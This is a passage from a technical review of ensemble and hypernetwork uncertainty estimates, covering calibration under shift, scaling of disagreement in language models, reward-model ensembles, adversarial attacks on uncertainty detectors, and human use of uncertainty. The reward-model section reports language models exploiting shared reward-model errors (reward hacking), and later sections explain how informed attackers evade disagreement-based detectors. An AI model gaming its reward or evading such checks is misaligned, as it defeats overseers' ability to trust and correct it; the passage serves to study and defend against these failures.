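Fitting a temperature on familiar data can also worsen a model's calibration under shift. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three older image models with three newer ones, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA. All six were single networks. On clean ImageNet photographs, the newer models were underconfident. ConvNeXt was 86.2% accurate with an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was 81.8% accurate with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling lowered ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's to 0.021.

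Hekler and colleagues then tested the models on 97 shifted versions of ImageNet. As artificial corruption became more severe, the older models' ECE rose and the newer models' ECE fell. The same happened on a newly collected set of ImageNet photographs, where ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older models and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer ones.

The newer models were underconfident before the shift, and the shift lowered their accuracy more than their confidence. The two errors partly cancelled, so a lower ECE here doesn't mean that the models detected the shift. Temperature scaling removes the original underconfidence. For example, suppose a two-class model is 80% confident and 86% accurate on familiar images, and 70% confident and 65% accurate on shifted ones. Scaling raises its confidence on familiar images to 86%, which matches its accuracy. The same temperature raises its confidence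 on shifted images to 75%, which doubles the gap from 5 to 10 points. For EVA, temperature scaling increased ECE by 0.018 at the second-highest level of corruption and by 0.034 at the highest. The more elaborate recalibration methods also made its calibration worse.

The newer models' advantage did not carry over to medicine. When Hekler and colleagues retrained four of the designs on photographs of skin lesions and corrupted the images, ECE rose along with the error rate for all four. They attribute the ImageNet results to pretraining on huge numbers of similar photographs, which medical researchers rarely have.

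### Satellite images under cloud

The least encouraging results for ensembles come from satellite images. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features. Eight were trained on satellite or aerial images, seven were trained on ordinary photographs, and one used random filters. They kept each encoder fixed and trained a linear classifier on its features, a common way of using such models. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the images at five levels.

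Cloud at the middle level reduced average accuracy from 84% to 34%, and the highest level reduced it to 15%. Confidence didn't fall nearly enough to match. The table shows average ECE on four classification tasks. Its last column averages the changes that Lehmann and colleagues report for each encoder.

| Encoder's training images | Clean | Middle level of cloud | With temperature scaling | With an ensemble |
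|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite or aerial | 0.034 | 0.400 | 0.403 | about 0.36 |
| Ordinary photographs | 0.038 | 0.241 | 0.251 | about 0.23 |

Temperature scaling did not help, as one would expect of a correction fitted to 400 clean images. The ensembles helped most with some of the satellite encoders and hardly at all with the others. For the satellite encoder Prithvi, the ensemble lowered expected calibration error (ECE) at the middle level of cloud but raised it at the highest.

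However, this is a weak test of deep ensembles, because each ensemble consisted of five linear classifiers on the same encoder. The loss of a linear classifier has only one basin, so separate runs can't reach the different solutions that Fort and colleagues credit for an ensemble's variety. The ensemble members were also trained with a different optimiser from the single classifier, which may account for some of the difference in results, whether it favours the ensemble or the single classifier. The results are better evidence about ensembles that save compute by sharing an encoder than about networks trained separately from the start.

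Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process helped more under severe cloud, roughly halving ECE with similar accuracy. But it tripled ECE on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the overconfidence originates in the encoder. Under corruption, the features from the satellite encoders changed less than those from the other encoders, although they lost just as much useful information. A classifier's confidence depends only on the features it receives, so if a cloudy field produces similar features to a clear one, the confidence will be similar too. This evidence is correlational, and one encoder, Panopticon, had stable features without being especially overconfident.

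The models' confidence also became a poor guide to which predictions to withhold as the cloud thickened. On clean images, leaving out the least confident 10% raised the accuracy of the rest, but this gain shrank towards zero in thicker cloud. The effect on a system that passes uncertain cases to a person depends on how the whole system works.

### Robust, calibrated or able to detect the change

"Reliable under shift" can mean that ensembles degrade less than single networks, that their probabilities stay calibrated, or that they can be used to detect changes in the data. The evidence for these three claims differs greatly.

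Ensembles usually degrade less under shift than their individual members. Ovadia and colleagues found this on images, text and advertising records, and Roschewitz and colleagues found it on realistic shifts. It is less clear that ensembles are especially robust, because Abe and colleagues found that they did about as well on shifted images as their accuracy on familiar images would predict. There is therefore little reason to expect an ensemble of five small networks to perform better at a new hospital than one larger network of the same accuracy.

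None of these studies supports the claim that ensembles remain calibrated under distribution shift. The ensembles' errors grow with the shift, and those that are well calibrated may be so only because underconfidence happened to offset the change. Ovadia and colleagues point out that, with enough labelled examples from the new setting, developers could measure the gap between confidence and accuracy and correct it. A hospital would therefore need to check the classifier on its own scans before relying on the probabilities.

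Ensembles can detect that a stream of images has changed much more easily than that one particular image is unfamiliar. In the study of BatchEnsemble, a deep ensemble's average disagreement was nearly five times as high on heavily corrupted images as on clean ones. A system that averaged disagreement over a thousand scans could easily notice a change of that size. But Abe and colleagues found that disagreement was almost the same for familiar and shifted images on which the members were equally uncertain, so a high value for a single scan could just as well come from a difficult but familiar case.

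None of the five studies of shift described here included a hypernetwork. The closest evidence is Haq's mixed results with very small regression networks and the two altered images on which Chan and colleagues tested HyperDM. Whether a hypernetwork's calibration survives shift as well as an ensemble's is an open question. The poor results for last-layer methods are a reason for caution about designs such as Hyper-V2X, which generates weights for only the last part of its network.

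Data from several hospitals would allow a fair test. Researchers would train a hypernetwork, ten separate networks and one larger network at the first hospital, tune them to the same accuracy, and fit every temperature using only that hospital's scans. If the ten networks then had a better Brier score than the larger one at the other hospitals, separate training would provide robustness beyond its effect on accuracy. If the hypernetwork matched the ten networks, its single training run would be enough. To test detection, researchers would pair scans from the old and new hospitals on which the members' average uncertainty was the same, and measure how often the members disagreed more on the new scan. A result near 50% would mean that disagreement adds nothing to the members' own confidence as a sign that a scan is unfamiliar.

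## Whether disagreement stays informative as models grow

Most of the experiments described so far used networks far smaller than today's language models. Researchers have found that separately trained networks disagree less as they grow, both in image classifiers and in language models, so a referral threshold chosen for a small model would refer fewer cases on a large one. Whether disagreement also becomes less informative depends on how fast the models' errors shrink.

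### Ensembles inside a network

In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Andreas Kirsch suggests that a large network may already act as an ensemble, with many parts whose different answers average out before they reach the output. The argument starts from ordinary ensembles:

1. Each training run produces a somewhat different network. As an ensemble gains members, its average prediction approaches the average over all possible runs.
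2. Two large ensembles therefore make nearly the same predictions, even on inputs where their own members disagree.
3. If someone treats each ensemble as one member of a bigger ensemble, the disagreement between these members approaches zero.
4. A wide network also adds up the outputs of many units, and many image networks average their features over the whole picture. If this works like averaging an ensemble's predictions, wide networks from separate runs should disagree less than narrow ones.

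It is a mathematical fact that the average predictions of large ensembles converge. If each training run is equally likely to produce a network that assigns pneumonia a probability of 99% or 1%, the predictions of single networks have a standard deviation of 49 percentage points, while averages over 64 networks have one of about 6. The networks within each group of 64 still disagree, but averaging hides their disagreement. The comparison between these averages and a single wide network is a hypothesis.

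Kirsch demonstrated the mathematical part by fitting four points from a noisy sine curve with ten ensembles. As each ensemble grew from 1 network to 64, the ensembles disagreed less, even in the gaps between the points. Ten random forests, which average decision trees instead of neural networks, behaved the same way. He also divided 24 CIFAR-10 networks into equal groups, ranging from 24 single networks to two ensembles of twelve. As the groups grew, their disagreement on images of house numbers fell towards zero and became slightly worse at separating those images from familiar ones. Some of that decline may come from having fewer groups, because two predictions give a noisier estimate of spread than 24 do.

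To test wide networks directly, he trained ten digit classifiers at each of seven widths and showed them pictures of clothing.

| Width | Extra disagreement on clothing | AUROC, disagreement | AUROC, total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 0.188 | 0.824 | 0.833 |
| ×8 | 0.144 | 0.842 | 0.847 |
| ×128 | about 0.100 | 0.848 | 0.851 |

The extra disagreement on clothing nearly halved, yet disagreement separated clothing from digits slightly better. Disagreement can shrink and still rank inputs correctly. This may not hold on harder tasks, since Fellaji and Pennerath, whose experiment Kirsch was repeating, found that detection became much worse on CIFAR-10 as networks got wider.

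Kirsch then looked for the hidden ensemble by searching one wide digit-classification network for ten sub-networks that overlapped as little as possible while still classifying the training digits. Their disagreement nearly matched that of ten separately trained networks of the same width. A single network can therefore yield sub-networks with varied predictions, but the search rewarded variety and may have created some of it. Kirsch accepts that the experiment does not prove his explanation.

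He also points to the theory of infinitely wide networks, in which every training run reaches the same function under certain conditions on the starting weights and learning rate. Those conditions matter because, in the linear model that Young analysed, ensemble members keep their initial disagreement wherever the training data don't constrain their predictions, no matter how many weights they have.

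### Error that every member shares

Kirsch's experiments measure how much disagreement shrinks, but not how much error remains for it to reveal. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured both. A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the preceding text, and its loss is the NLL of the token that follows. Even a perfect model would have some loss, because the preceding text rarely settles what comes next. This is the *irreducible loss*, E. The rest of the members' average loss splits in two:

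average member loss − E = (average member loss − ensemble loss) + (ensemble loss − E)

The first bracket is what the ensemble gains by combining its members. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues average the logarithms of the members' probabilities and rescale the results to sum to one, so the gain depends only on how much the predictions differ. It is zero if they agree, and 1.61 if one member gives two answers 99% and 1% and the other gives them 1% and 99%, whichever answer is right. The second bracket is the members' shared error, which remains after averaging. They call the gain "visible" and the shared error "invisible" because disagreement can reveal only the gain.

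Limited capacity is one source of error that ensemble members share. If a language model were so small that it could learn only how common each word is, every training run would learn the same frequencies and the members would agree. Their predictions would even be calibrated, but would ignore the context. The usual entropy split would classify the uncertainty that context could have reduced as aleatoric, because it appears as entropy in each member's own prediction. Larger models have subtler limits, but a pattern too complicated for one network of a given size is likely to be missing from all of them. Shared gaps in the training data add to the shared error.

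### How fast each part shrinks

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested 72 combinations of public models on web pages collected in August 2026, to limit overlap with the models' training data. The cleanest comparisons used the Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi families, whose developers trained several copies of the same model from different random starts. The researchers also paired similar-sized models from two generations of Qwen, and trained small models of their own that predict text one character at a time.

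In each family, disagreement fell roughly in proportion to N^(−γ), where N is the number of parameters. The same kind of curve, with exponent α, was fitted to the shared error. The last two columns convert the exponents into the expected fall when N grows tenfold.

| Family | Parameters | γ (disagreement) | α (shared error) | Fall in disagreement | Fall in shared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
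| Pythia | 70–405 million | 0.200 | 0.285 | 37% | 48% |
| DataDecide, C4 text | 76 million–1.3 billion | 0.162 | 0.240 | 31% | 43% |
| DataDecide, Dolma text | 191 million–1.3 billion | 0.152 | 0.256 | 30% | 45% |
| Qwen pairs | 0.5–15 billion | 0.118 | 0.276 | 24% | 47% |
| Delphi | 0.4–9.7 billion | 0.200 | 0.326 | 37% | 53% |
| Character models | 0.9–170 million | 0.082 | 0.170 | 17% | 32% |

The exponents depend somewhat on which models the fit includes. Adding the two smallest Pythia sizes lowers that family's γ to 0.138. Mutual information gave similar exponents for the public models. Disagreement declines slowly in every case. At γ = 0.2, halving it takes 32 times as many parameters, and at 0.118 it takes roughly 350 times as many. The decline is probably slow because disagreement persists on tokens that are hard to predict. In the Pythia models, it fell quickly on easy tokens and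 much more slowly on hard ones.

The table shows measurements from two Delphi models as an example of a nearly tenfold increase. Losses are in nats per byte of text, and the disagreement includes the correction for a small ensemble. The table uses the researchers' best estimate of E, 0.317.

| | 998 million parameters | 9.7 billion parameters | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average member loss | 0.583 | 0.446 | −23% |
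| Loss above E | 0.266 | 0.129 | −51% |
| Disagreement | 0.025 | 0.016 | −35% |
| Shared error | 0.241 | 0.113 | −53% |
| Disagreement as a share of loss above E | 9.4% | 12.6% | +3.2 points |

Disagreement shrank by a third, consistent with Kirsch's hypothesis. But the shared error shrank by half, so disagreement made up a larger fraction of the remaining error. The two findings are therefore compatible. A fixed referral threshold would still have to be lower for the larger model. The developers also trained larger Delphi models on more text, so the example does not isolate the effect of size.

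Whether the share grows, and by how much, depends on the irreducible loss E, which is unknown. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues consider values from 0.260 to 0.334 plausible. The upper limit is the lowest loss that any model reached on this text, since no model's expected loss can be below E. In the Delphi example, the share grows from 7.8% to 8.7% at the lower limit and from 10.1% to 14.4% at the upper limit. If E were zero, the share would fall from 4.3% to 3.6%, but the text would have to be perfectly predictable. According to the researchers' fits, the share grows in all the public families if E is above about 0.20. The fall in disagreement itself doesn't depend on E.

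Even on the favourable assumptions, ensemble members share more than 85% of the larger Delphi model's remaining error. If the curves are extended to a trillion parameters with the central estimate of E, 17% to 33% of the remaining error in public-model ensembles would show up as disagreement. Low disagreement in a large language model would therefore still be poor evidence that the model has little left to learn.

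Disagreement may still help identify poor predictions. To test this, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a stronger model as a stand-in for the true probabilities and measured how far the members' predictions were from its predictions. At the largest size tested in each public family, disagreement explained 27% to 54% of the variation in this error, compared with 10% to 27% for the entropy of a single member. For the character models, entropy did better at every size. For Qwen and Delphi, the stand-in was a larger model from the same family. Using a stand-in probably favours disagreement, because the measured error leaves out errors that the stand-in shares with the members.

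The slow fall in disagreement also bears on Abe and colleagues' finding that one larger network can match an ensemble. If the curves continue, ensembles will eventually have a lower loss than a single network with the same total number of parameters. On ordinary text, most of the ensembles tested still did worse than the single network. For Pythia, the predicted crossover lies between 3 trillion and 1,600 trillion parameters per member, a range too wide to guide a choice between the two. Many ensembles already did better on specialised material such as chess games and sheet music in text form, where members disagreed more.

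### Members that share part of their training

Few users can afford to train several large language models from scratch. *Late branching* reduces the cost by training one model part of the way, copying it, and continuing each copy with the remaining data in a different order. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this on their character models and compared the disagreement with that of fully separate runs:

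share of disagreement lost ≈ 0.857 × (shared fraction of training)^0.445

Branching halfway through training saves a quarter of the computation for a pair of models, but by this formula it loses about 63% of the disagreement. Branching for only the last tenth loses about 82%. These figures are tentative because the experiment had one branched pair for each size and branching point, and no model had more than about 170 million parameters. But the loss of disagreement is consistent with Fort and colleagues' finding that networks from a single run make similar predictions.

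Rewarding one copy for disagreeing with the other, in an attempt to restore the lost variety, raised disagreement by a factor of 2.3 to 2.7. But the members' average loss rose by almost as much as the extra disagreement, and sometimes by more, so the ensemble's loss hardly changed. More disagreement therefore doesn't improve an ensemble if it comes from making the members worse.

*LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) shares even more between members. It keeps a pretrained model's weights W fixed and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, W has 16.8 million weights, while a rank-8 correction has about 66,000. A LoRA ensemble trains several corrections for the same pretrained model. B starts at zero, so every member begins with the pretrained model's predictions and the same gaps in what it learned. Training can then move each member only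 in a limited set of directions.

In the character-model tests, pairs of LoRA members disagreed a half to a quarter as much as copies that continued training all their weights from the same point. Those copies had already lost most of the disagreement between separate runs. Even when the rank was raised to half the network's width, the LoRA members disagreed less than half as much as the copies. They also used a different optimiser, so the restriction on their weights may not explain the whole difference. Mühlematter and colleagues (2026) reported good variety and calibration for LoRA ensembles in classification, but they compared them with other ensembles built on one pretrained model. A LoRA ensemble can do well in that comparison and still miss most of the variety that separate pretraining would provide.

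### Ensembles of reward models

Researchers had already met this problem when they used ensembles to make language-model training safer. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to score the answers they prefer more highly. Researchers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. It may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so its scores keep rising while its answers get worse. This is called *reward hacking* or *overoptimisation*.

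Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used disagreement as a warning of such mistakes. They trained five reward models from one pretrained model with different random seeds, and tried three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement,

score = mean − λ × variance

If four models give an answer 1 point and the fifth mistakenly gives it 6, the mean is 2 and the variance is 4. Subtracting the variance times λ = 0.5 lowers the answer's score to 0. An answer that all five models score at 1.5 has no variance to subtract, so it now ranks above the first answer, although it would rank below it on the mean alone.

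Coste and colleagues measured success cheaply by replacing human judges with a large "gold" reward model, which also labelled the training data for the smaller ones. In some experiments they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human inconsistency. When the system generated up to 12,500 answers and chose the one with the highest score, using the ensemble's lowest score and penalising disagreement both prevented overoptimisation. With reversed labels, the ensembles ended about 75% better than single reward models, as judged by the gold model. When the language model was trained on the scores, both methods reduced overoptimisation, but they eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

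Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each on preferences to produce five reward models. This let them compare ensembles whose members had different pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. All 25 reward models of a given size had similar accuracy on familiar data, but two with different pretraining disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time.

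When a single reward model was used to choose the best of many sampled summaries of online posts, the chosen summary beat the original model's summary 85.3% of the time. Choosing by an ensemble's mean score raised this to 87.3% when the members shared pretraining and 90% when they were pretrained separately. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement usually made little difference, so most of the benefit came from averaging.

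The language models still exploited errors that all the reward models shared, even when the reward models had been pretrained separately. A model trained for helpfulness wrote about half its answers as lists, compared with 8% of the answers in the human preference data. Training for summary quality doubled the length of summaries, while training for factual accuracy made them short and led the model to leave out numbers. All the reward models gave these outputs high scores, so their disagreement gave no warning. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that training pushes the language model towards unfamiliar answers, on which the reward models can all make the same extrapolation error.

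Later work focused on reducing the compute that ensembles require. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives the members one shared encoder and a separate final layer each. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than ensembles that differed only in the final layer. It also describes averaging the parameters of several reward models into one, after which there is no disagreement to measure. None of these designs keeps the separate pretraining that worked best for Eisenstein and colleagues. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) repeats their conclusion that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it unless they are given further information about unfamiliar answers.

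### Hypernetworks at this scale

The scaling measurements cover separate runs, branched copies and LoRA members, but not weight sets from a hypernetwork. The hypernetwork experiments described earlier used much smaller primary networks, so they don't show how disagreement between generated members changes with size. Generating every weight would be even less practical for a large language model than for the vision models mentioned earlier.

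A hypernetwork could generate LoRA corrections, which would make thousands of ensemble members practical. But those members would share a generator as well as the pretrained model that any LoRA ensemble shares, so drawing more of them would not remove their shared error.

A useful test would train such a hypernetwork at several sizes in a family that already has separately pretrained copies, such as Delphi. Researchers would report the generated members' disagreement alongside their average loss, so that disagreement gained by making the members worse would not count as success. If the generated members disagreed much less than the separate copies at every size, the hypernetwork would be missing uncertainty that separate training can reveal. If the gap closed as the models grew, the case for generating members instead of training them separately would be much stronger.

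## Whether the signals hold up under deliberate attack

People sometimes deliberately choose the inputs most likely to mislead a network, unlike accidental changes such as bad weather or a new scanner. A borrower, for example, may gain if a bank's classifier is confidently wrong about a loan. Disagreement between weight sets reveals many adversarial inputs (those altered slightly to cause an error) if the attacker doesn't know that disagreement is being checked. Attackers who do know have usually avoided detection, although they often need to alter the input more.

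### Why different weight sets were expected to help

The pixel changes that most affect a network's answer depend on its weights, so a change tuned to one weight set might have little effect on another, and their predictions would disagree. They might also disagree because adversarial images may lie away from natural ones, in regions where the training data don't constrain the predictions and weight sets can extrapolate differently (Smith and Gal, 2018, *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*).

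A simple calculation shows when this works. Suppose each member multiplies 10,000 pixel values by weights of +0.1 or −0.1 and adds the results, and the attacker can change each pixel by 1% of its range. The table shows how far the attacker can move a member's score on average. The weights of "unrelated" members have random signs. "Related" members each match a common pattern of signs at 85% of the pixels, as might happen if they learned similar features from the same data.

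| Members the attack is tuned to | Unrelated: those members | Unrelated: a new member | Related: those members | Related: a new member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | about 0 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 3.8 | about 0 | 7.1 | 6.6 |
| 100 | 0.8 | about 0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

If the ensemble members are unrelated, an attack on one has almost no effect on the others, as advocates hoped. But an attacker who knows all five members can shift all their outputs by 3.8. If the members are related, an attack on many of them follows the pattern they share. It shifts every member's output about equally, including those whose weights the attacker has never seen, so disagreement between members does not reveal the attack.

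Real networks often behave like the related members. Adversarial inputs made for one network frequently fool another, which researchers call *transfer*. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) trained two digit classifiers on separate halves of the data. Images altered to fool one also fooled the other 98% of the time, though the changes were about two and a half times as large as those needed to fool a network the attacker could inspect.

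An input that evades one detector may not evade another. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) made inputs that evaded one of three detectors. These inputs also evaded another detector 18% to 96% of the time, depending on the pair.

### Which attacker the early claims tested

An attacker who knows only one member of an ensemble has to rely on inputs that fool that member also fooling the others. An attacker who knows the whole method can sample many sets of weights and optimize the change to the input against their average prediction. Several early claims of robustness relied on tests with the weaker attacker, or on faulty implementations of the stronger one.

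Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, reported that a Bayesian network was much more robust than an ordinary one. They made the attacks against a network with fixed weights, so they were testing whether those attacks transfer to the Bayesian one. Two 2017 papers, *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* and Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae's *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, concluded that uncertainty could help identify adversarial images, but both used simple attacks that did not try to keep uncertainty low.

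In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) checked the code behind several other claims. Zhang and colleagues (2021) had tuned their attack to one randomly drawn weight set. Carbone and colleagues (2020) and Bortolussi and colleagues (2022) had used many weight sets but did not attack the averaged prediction correctly, and numerical errors made their attack ineffective on many images. The latter two groups had reported 97% accuracy under attack for a digit classifier with weights from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, but Feng and colleagues measured 2% after correcting the errors.

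Smith and Gal did attack the dropout network they tested, which classified photographs of cats and dogs, but only to change its answer. They reported AUROCs of up to 0.73 for detecting the altered images by mutual information. Feng and colleagues found errors in this code too, and after correcting them found detection no better than chance.

Smith and Gal pointed out that mutual information is limited as a measure of ensemble disagreement because it can't exceed the entropy of the average prediction. If an attacker pushes the average prediction for two classes to 99/1, mutual information can be at most 0.08 bits. Making the ensemble confidently wrong therefore leaves little measured disagreement, even if the attacker never targets it.

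### Detectors against informed attackers

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors, including one by Feinman and colleagues that flags an input if the predictions from 30 dropout passes vary too much. On digits, it caught 96% of simple attacks with false alarms on fewer than 1% of normal images. When the attacker was unaware of the detector, it caught 75% of stronger attacks on digits and 95% on CIFAR-10.

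Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack failed, as the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. They then designed an attack against many dropout networks at once, which succeeded 98% of the time. Had they stopped after the first attempt, the detector would have looked much more secure than it was. The successful attack needed changes 1.8 times as large as for an undefended network on digits, and about five times as large on CIFAR-10. The changes to the digits were almost noticeable, but those to the CIFAR-10 photographs were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten defences that was "not completely broken".

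He et al. attacked an ensemble designed to make its members disagree. One member classified all ten digits, while the others specialised in subsets of digits that attacks often confuse. The system treated disagreement as a sign of attack. An attacker who knew about the defence made all the relevant members agree on a wrong digit, chosen at random in advance, for every test image. The changes to the images were 81% larger than those needed to fool a single classifier. This was a small test on digits and did not use a standard deep ensemble, but it shows that even members trained for different tasks can be fooled together.

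Feng and colleagues ran a broader test of four Bayesian methods. They mixed equal numbers of normal and altered images, discarded the most uncertain first, and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over all discard rates. If the network classifies every normal image correctly and every altered one wrongly, a perfect detector scores 87.5%, random discarding scores 50%, and a detector that discards all the normal images first scores 12.5%. The table shows the results when the attacker targeted both the class and the total uncertainty.

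| Method | Digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 60% | 41% | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 27% | 29% | 20% |
| Independent bell curves | 20% | 25% | 20% |
| Function-space variational inference | 18% | 24% | 20% |

Most of the scores are far below 50%, so these networks were usually more confident about the altered images than about the normal ones. In many cases, attacks that targeted only the class did nearly as much damage, which is consistent with the limit on mutual information. Feng and colleagues found no advantage in using epistemic instead of total uncertainty.

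Smith and Gal had blamed dropout's weakness on its crude approximation of the posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the most faithful approximation of the four methods, did best on both data sets where the researchers could use it, which gives this explanation some support. But it still did worse than chance on clothing, and its accuracy on attacked digits was below 1%. The attacker could change each pixel of a digit by up to 30% of its range, which is easy to see. On CIFAR-10 the limit was only about 3%, and the detectors failed there too. None of the four methods was a deep ensemble.

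### Changing the confidence but not the class

An attacker can also disrupt referral without causing any new misclassifications. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, altered images to make a network less confident in its correct answers and more confident in its wrong ones, while every predicted class stayed the same. Monitoring accuracy would not reveal the attack, but the system would refer easy cases to people and answer the ones it got wrong.

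The test used a deep ensemble of five ImageNet classifiers with an accuracy of 77.61%. The attacker could see the ensemble's predicted labels but not its weights, and designed the changes to the images using other networks. The table shows the error rate among the answers the system keeps, averaged over all possible referral rates.

| Largest allowed change to a colour value | Attack designed on different architectures | Attack designed on the same architecture |
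|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| 0.05% of the range | 7.5% | 8.3% |
| 0.5% | 18.2% | 27.9% |
| 5% | 29.1% | 38.1% |

Referring cases at random would give an average error rate of 22.4%, the same as the ensemble's overall error rate. Under the strongest attacks, using the ensemble's confidence to choose which cases to refer was therefore worse than choosing at random. A single network of the same design did even worse, at 45.7%, and larger ensembles resisted better than smaller ones. Ensembles offer some protection, but not enough to keep their confidence useful here.

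This attack is limited in practice because the attacker must know which of the ensemble's answers are right. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that another accurate model could supply the labels, or that an attacker might not need them. For example, someone trying to bankrupt a lender could raise the model's confidence in every loan approval. The experiment used the ensemble's average probability as its confidence, so it doesn't directly show how the attack affects mutual information.

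Attacks can also hide that an input is unfamiliar. Feng and colleagues altered pictures of house numbers before showing them to a dropout network trained on CIFAR-10. The average accuracy after discarding uncertain images fell from 78% to 15%, because the network now discarded familiar photographs first. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) found that small changes nearly erased the difference in entropy between digits and letters. Raising the entropy of digits was easier than lowering that of letters, so causing false alarms may be easier than hiding unfamiliar inputs. Their classifier had only two hidden layers of ten units each.

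### Fresh random weights as a defence

Defenders can reply that these attacks took more effort. If a system draws new weights for every input, the attacker can't tailor an altered input to the exact networks that will process it. Carlini and Wagner found that with dropout, an attacker with full knowledge of the system had to work nearly as hard as one who had to rely on attacks transferred from another model, and in 2017 they considered randomisation the most promising direction for future defences. A hypernetwork could take this further by generating new sets of weights with little computation.

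But an attacker who has the generator can draw weight sets too. In the calculation above, new weights protect the system only if the members are unrelated. Feng and colleagues needed only ten weight sets at each step of their attack to fool the average of 100 sets. Randomness therefore helps only to the extent that the weight sets have different weaknesses. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) describes a defence that trains the random weights within limits to address this, based partly on how similarly they respond to small changes in the input (their gradient similarity).

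Recent work on hypernetworks has also tried to make predictions more robust. *AdROD* (2026) uses a hypernetwork to generate low-rank corrections to the weights of an object detector for self-driving cars. Accuracy was highest at rank 32, but robustness fell as the rank rose, so the designers chose rank 4. *SHIELD* (2025) uses hypernetworks to resist attacks while a network learns a series of tasks. Correct predictions on altered images don't show that disagreement would reveal an attack. The earlier adversarial tests of Bayesian hypernetworks and HyperGAN don't settle this either, because those attacks targeted the predicted class and not the disagreement.

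A convincing test of fresh random weights would follow the recommendations of Carlini and Wagner and Feng and colleagues, with some additions for generated weights:

1. Give the attacker the generator, and increase the number of weight sets in the attack until its success rate stops rising.
2. Attack the average prediction, and target the class and the disagreement together.
3. Judge the altered inputs with weight sets drawn after the attack is finished.
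4. Report how many attacks the detector catches at a fixed false-alarm rate, such as 1%, on more than one data set and not just on digits.
5. Allow larger and larger changes until the defence fails. If it never does, check the attack for numerical errors.
6. Compare the size of the changes and the attacker's computation with those needed against a single network of equal accuracy, including one trained on adversarial examples.

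According to Feng and colleagues, adversarial training is the defence that has held up best against years of attacks on accuracy. But Galil and El-Yaniv found that it gave little protection against their attack on confidence.

### What low disagreement can rule out

Low disagreement is weaker evidence that an image is not adversarial when the attacker knows about the detector. Suppose that 1% of incoming images are adversarial and that the detector wrongly flags 1% of normal images. At the catch rate Carlini and Wagner measured for strong but unaware attacks on digits, 25% of the adversarial images would pass. An image that passes would then have a 0.25% chance of being adversarial, down from 1%. With the informed attack, 98% of the adversarial images would pass, and the chance would be 0.99%.

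A security system may therefore treat low disagreement as evidence against a careless attack, but not as evidence that an input is genuine or that the answer is right. High disagreement doesn't prove an attack, since difficult inputs also cause it. Attackers can also raise uncertainty deliberately to flood reviewers with false alarms. Disagreement can still help find accidental errors when the operator controls the whole path from the camera or scanner to the network, but the operator needs some other reason to trust inputs from people who gain from a wrong answer.

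## Whether people decide better when shown a model's uncertainty

In many high-stakes uses, the model only gives advice and a person makes the final decision. Showing the model's uncertainty is meant to help people follow its advice when the uncertainty is low and rely on their own judgment when it is high. In most experiments so far, showing uncertainty changed how much people trusted the model, how confident they felt or how carefully they checked its answers, but did not clearly make their decisions more accurate. Only one of the experiments described here used uncertainty estimates from several networks, and none isolated the effect of showing people how much the networks disagreed.

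### Four conditions for a benefit

An uncertainty display can improve decisions in the way researchers hope only if four conditions hold:

1. The uncertainty tends to be higher on cases the model gets wrong.
2. The person understands the display.
3. The person acts on it, relying less on the model when its uncertainty is high.
4. The person does better than the model on those uncertain cases.

Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 scans correctly and marks 20 as uncertain, including 12 that it got wrong. A doctor who accepts its other 80 predictions will get 72 of those scans right. If the doctor judges the 20 uncertain scans without the model and gets 14 right, the total rises from 80 to 86. If the doctor gets only 8 of them right, as the model did, the total stays at 80. If the model had instead marked 20 scans at random, it would have classified an average of 16 of them correctly, so a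 doctor who got 14 right would reduce the total to 78 on average.

Most of the evidence in the earlier sections concerns the first condition. Shared errors violate it, because members that make the same error disagree little, which encourages the doctor to accept their mistake. The other three conditions depend on people, so calibration scores and AUROCs cannot test them.

### Trust, confidence, speed and agreement

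Many experiments measure how much people trust the model, how confident they are, how fast they work or how often they agree with the model, but none of these measures shows whether they make better decisions. More trust helps only when the model is reliable, and a doctor can finish sooner by checking less.

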